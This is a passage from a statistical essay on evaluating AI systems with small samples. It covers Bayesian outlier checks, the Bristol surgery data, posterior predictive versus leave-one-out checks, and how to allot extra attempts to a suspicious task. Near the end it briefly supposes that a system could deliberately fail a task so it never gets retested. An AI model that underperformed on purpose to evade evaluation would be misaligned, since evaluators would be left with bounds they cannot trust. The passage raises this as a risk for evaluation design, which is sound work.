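An evaluator can also keep the population distribution and check whether a task fits it, by fitting the model to the other tasks and comparing its prediction for the omitted task with the actual result. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, use this check to distinguish extreme units (here, tasks), which lie in the tail of the population, from divergent ones, which don't seem to belong to it and are the only ones that count as evidence against the model.

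For counts, they use the mid-p-value when only high results are of interest:

P(predicted count > observed count) + ½ · P(predicted count = observed count)

Marshall and Spiegelhalter's example comes from the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In the inquiry's data on children under one, 41 of 143 operations at Bristol ended in death (28.7%), compared with 11.2% at eleven other English hospitals. When a logit-normal model was fitted without Bristol, Bristol's mid-p-value was 0.002. They suggest multiplying small p-values by the number of units tested, as a rough guide. For 12 hospitals this gives 0.024, so Bristol's result still stands out.

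They then divided all the numbers by about ten. Bristol now had 4 deaths in 14 operations, almost the same rate as before, but the p-value rose to 0.056, or about 0.67 after the adjustment. An evaluator with ten attempts per task has even less data.

In data set A, fixing the population at Beta(1, 19) makes the prediction for task T simple, since the other tasks' results don't affect it. The probability of s or more successes in ten attempts is

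P(3 or more) = (10 · 9 · 8) / (29 · 28 · 27) = 0.033

Task T's mid-p-value is 0.021, which looks unusual for one task. But a set of twenty tasks from this population has a 49% chance of including at least one with three or more successes, so by this check task T is extreme but not divergent.

The population distribution could still be wrong. Beta(1, 19) predicts that about 13 of the 20 tasks will have no successes, and it gives only a 0.2% chance that 19 or more will have none. An evaluator who checked only the highest score would miss this conflict, because it comes from the failures on the other tasks.

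If the evaluator estimates the population distribution from the other 19 tasks, the chance of three or more successes on task T depends on how much the model lets success rates vary between tasks. With a uniform prior on the population mean and complete pooling, that chance is 0.00009, or 0.0018 after multiplying by 20 to account for the 20 tasks. At the opposite extreme, where the AI system solves each task always or never, the chance is 0.048, which is unremarkable among 20 tasks. The evaluator can't determine from the 19 never-solved tasks which extreme is closer to the truth.

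This makes the check most useful to an evaluator who has assumed that the tasks are very similar. Marshall and Spiegelhalter repeated the Bristol analysis with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 on the standard deviation between hospitals, the same prior as in the first HiBayES example. Bristol's p-value fell from 0.002 to 0.00001. If the analyst leaves the exceptional unit out, a prior that would shrink it more also makes its result look more surprising.

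The check can't help with data set B. Based on the other 19 tasks, task T has about a 5% chance of at least one success at either extreme, and a result that unusual is expected among twenty tasks.

### Why the usual check misses the conflict

The most common way to check a Bayesian model is the posterior predictive check. The analyst fits the model to all the data, simulates new results from the posterior, and sees whether the real results look unusual beside them. This uses the data twice, because the results the analyst is checking have already influenced the simulation.

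Task T, with three successes in ten attempts, shows the effect. Under the Beta(1, 19) prior, the chance of three or more successes is 3.3%. Updating on the task's own result gives a Beta(4, 26) posterior, which raises the chance of three or more successes in ten new attempts to 16%. The result looks less unusual under the posterior because the posterior already includes it.

In the Bristol data, the same mistake raised the p-value from 0.002 to 0.23. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, found the same problem with a beta-binomial model of those hospitals, using the highest observed death rate as the test statistic. The posterior predictive p-value was again 0.23, while their preferred check, the partial posterior predictive, gave 0.00. This check divides the likelihood by the density of the test statistic, so the fit uses all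 the information in the data except the value under test.

Another example has five groups, four with averages between 1.34 and 1.67 and one with 4.44. The posterior predictive check gave a p-value of 0.40, while the partial posterior predictive check gave 0.01. In simulations with ten groups from a log-normal population, which has a much longer upper tail than the normal model assumes, the partial check gave a p-value of 0.05 or less in 42% of runs and the posterior predictive check in none. Even the partial check therefore missed the wrong tail in more than half the runs, so when there are few groups, a high p-value from either check is weak evidence that the model fits.

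Bayarri and Castellanos regard small posterior predictive p-values as safe evidence of a conflict between the model and the data, but say larger ones can't support the model. A published reply, *Comment* (2007), defends posterior predictive checking but agrees that cross-validation and simulating new groups are both good ideas.

Simulating new groups is a useful compromise. The analyst keeps the fitted population but draws new success rates from it instead of reusing each task's own posterior. For Bristol, this gave a p-value of 0.024 without leaving out any data. Marshall and Spiegelhalter recommend it as a first screen, followed by leave-one-out checks on suspicious units, because refitting a large model for every unit can be slow. *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) offers a faster approximation for large models. An evaluator with twenty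 tasks and a beta-binomial model can simply refit the model twenty times, leaving out one task each time.

### A solvable task with no successes

All of these methods work only if the exceptional task also has an exceptional observed result. If task T has a true success rate of 0.2, it has an 11% chance of ten failures in a row, and at 0.1 the chance is 35%. The evaluator would then see data set C.

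Data set C would trigger none of the protections. A cap on how far an estimate can be lowered has no effect when the observed rate is zero. The Cauchy population lowers the estimate slightly, and under the mixture the probability that the task stands apart falls from 50% to 12%. In a leave-one-out check, ten failures are exactly what one would predict from the other tasks. Heavy tails and mixtures can still raise the upper bound, but only because the evaluator assumed beforehand that exceptions were possible.

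Better elicitation might reveal an exceptional task, since a system can fail because of the test set-up, as in Lamberti's editing experiment. Outside knowledge can also help, just as Clemente's earlier seasons showed that he was an unusually good hitter. An evaluator who knows that the AI system does well on similar work elsewhere has a reason to treat a task separately before seeing its success count. Without such knowledge, the evaluator can only run more attempts.

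### What forty more attempts would settle

In data set B, the single success on task T at least identifies a task to investigate. The maximum likelihood estimate of the task's success rate is 0.005, but the observed rate is 0.10. The evaluator could decide in advance to make 40 new attempts at task T and base the new limit only on those.

| Successes in 40 new attempts | Probability if the true rate is 0.005 | Probability if the true rate is 0.10 |
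|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 or more | 1.7% | 92% |

Two or more successes would be strong evidence against the pooled estimate. Four successes, the number expected at a rate of 0.10, would give a 95% lower limit of 0.035, seven times the pooled estimate, and an upper limit of 0.214. No successes would reduce the upper limit for task T from 0.394 to 0.072.

Spreading the 40 attempts evenly would give each task only two more. If task T's true rate is 0.10, it would then have a 19% chance of at least one more success, compared with 98.5% if it received all 40. Giving task T all 40 would also reduce the population's influence on its estimate in a pooled analysis. At a concentration of 20, the weight on task T's own record would rise from 33% to 71%.

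Choosing task T because of its first result weakens the guarantee for the whole set. The system could fail the task with the highest success rate ten times, so that the task never gets a second test, or it could do unusually badly on the second test. Each route has up to a 5% chance of making that task's limit too low, so the overall risk could approach 10%. Using 97.5% limits at both stages keeps the overall risk within 5%, but raises the limit for each never-solved task from 0.259 to 0.308.

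Forty failures on task T would not change the limits for the other nineteen tasks, so the bound on the highest task rate would be 0.308. Data set C has no successes to help the evaluator decide which tasks should get extra attempts. Lowering the no-pooling limit to 0.072 for every task would take 40 attempts without a success on each of the twenty, or 800 in all.
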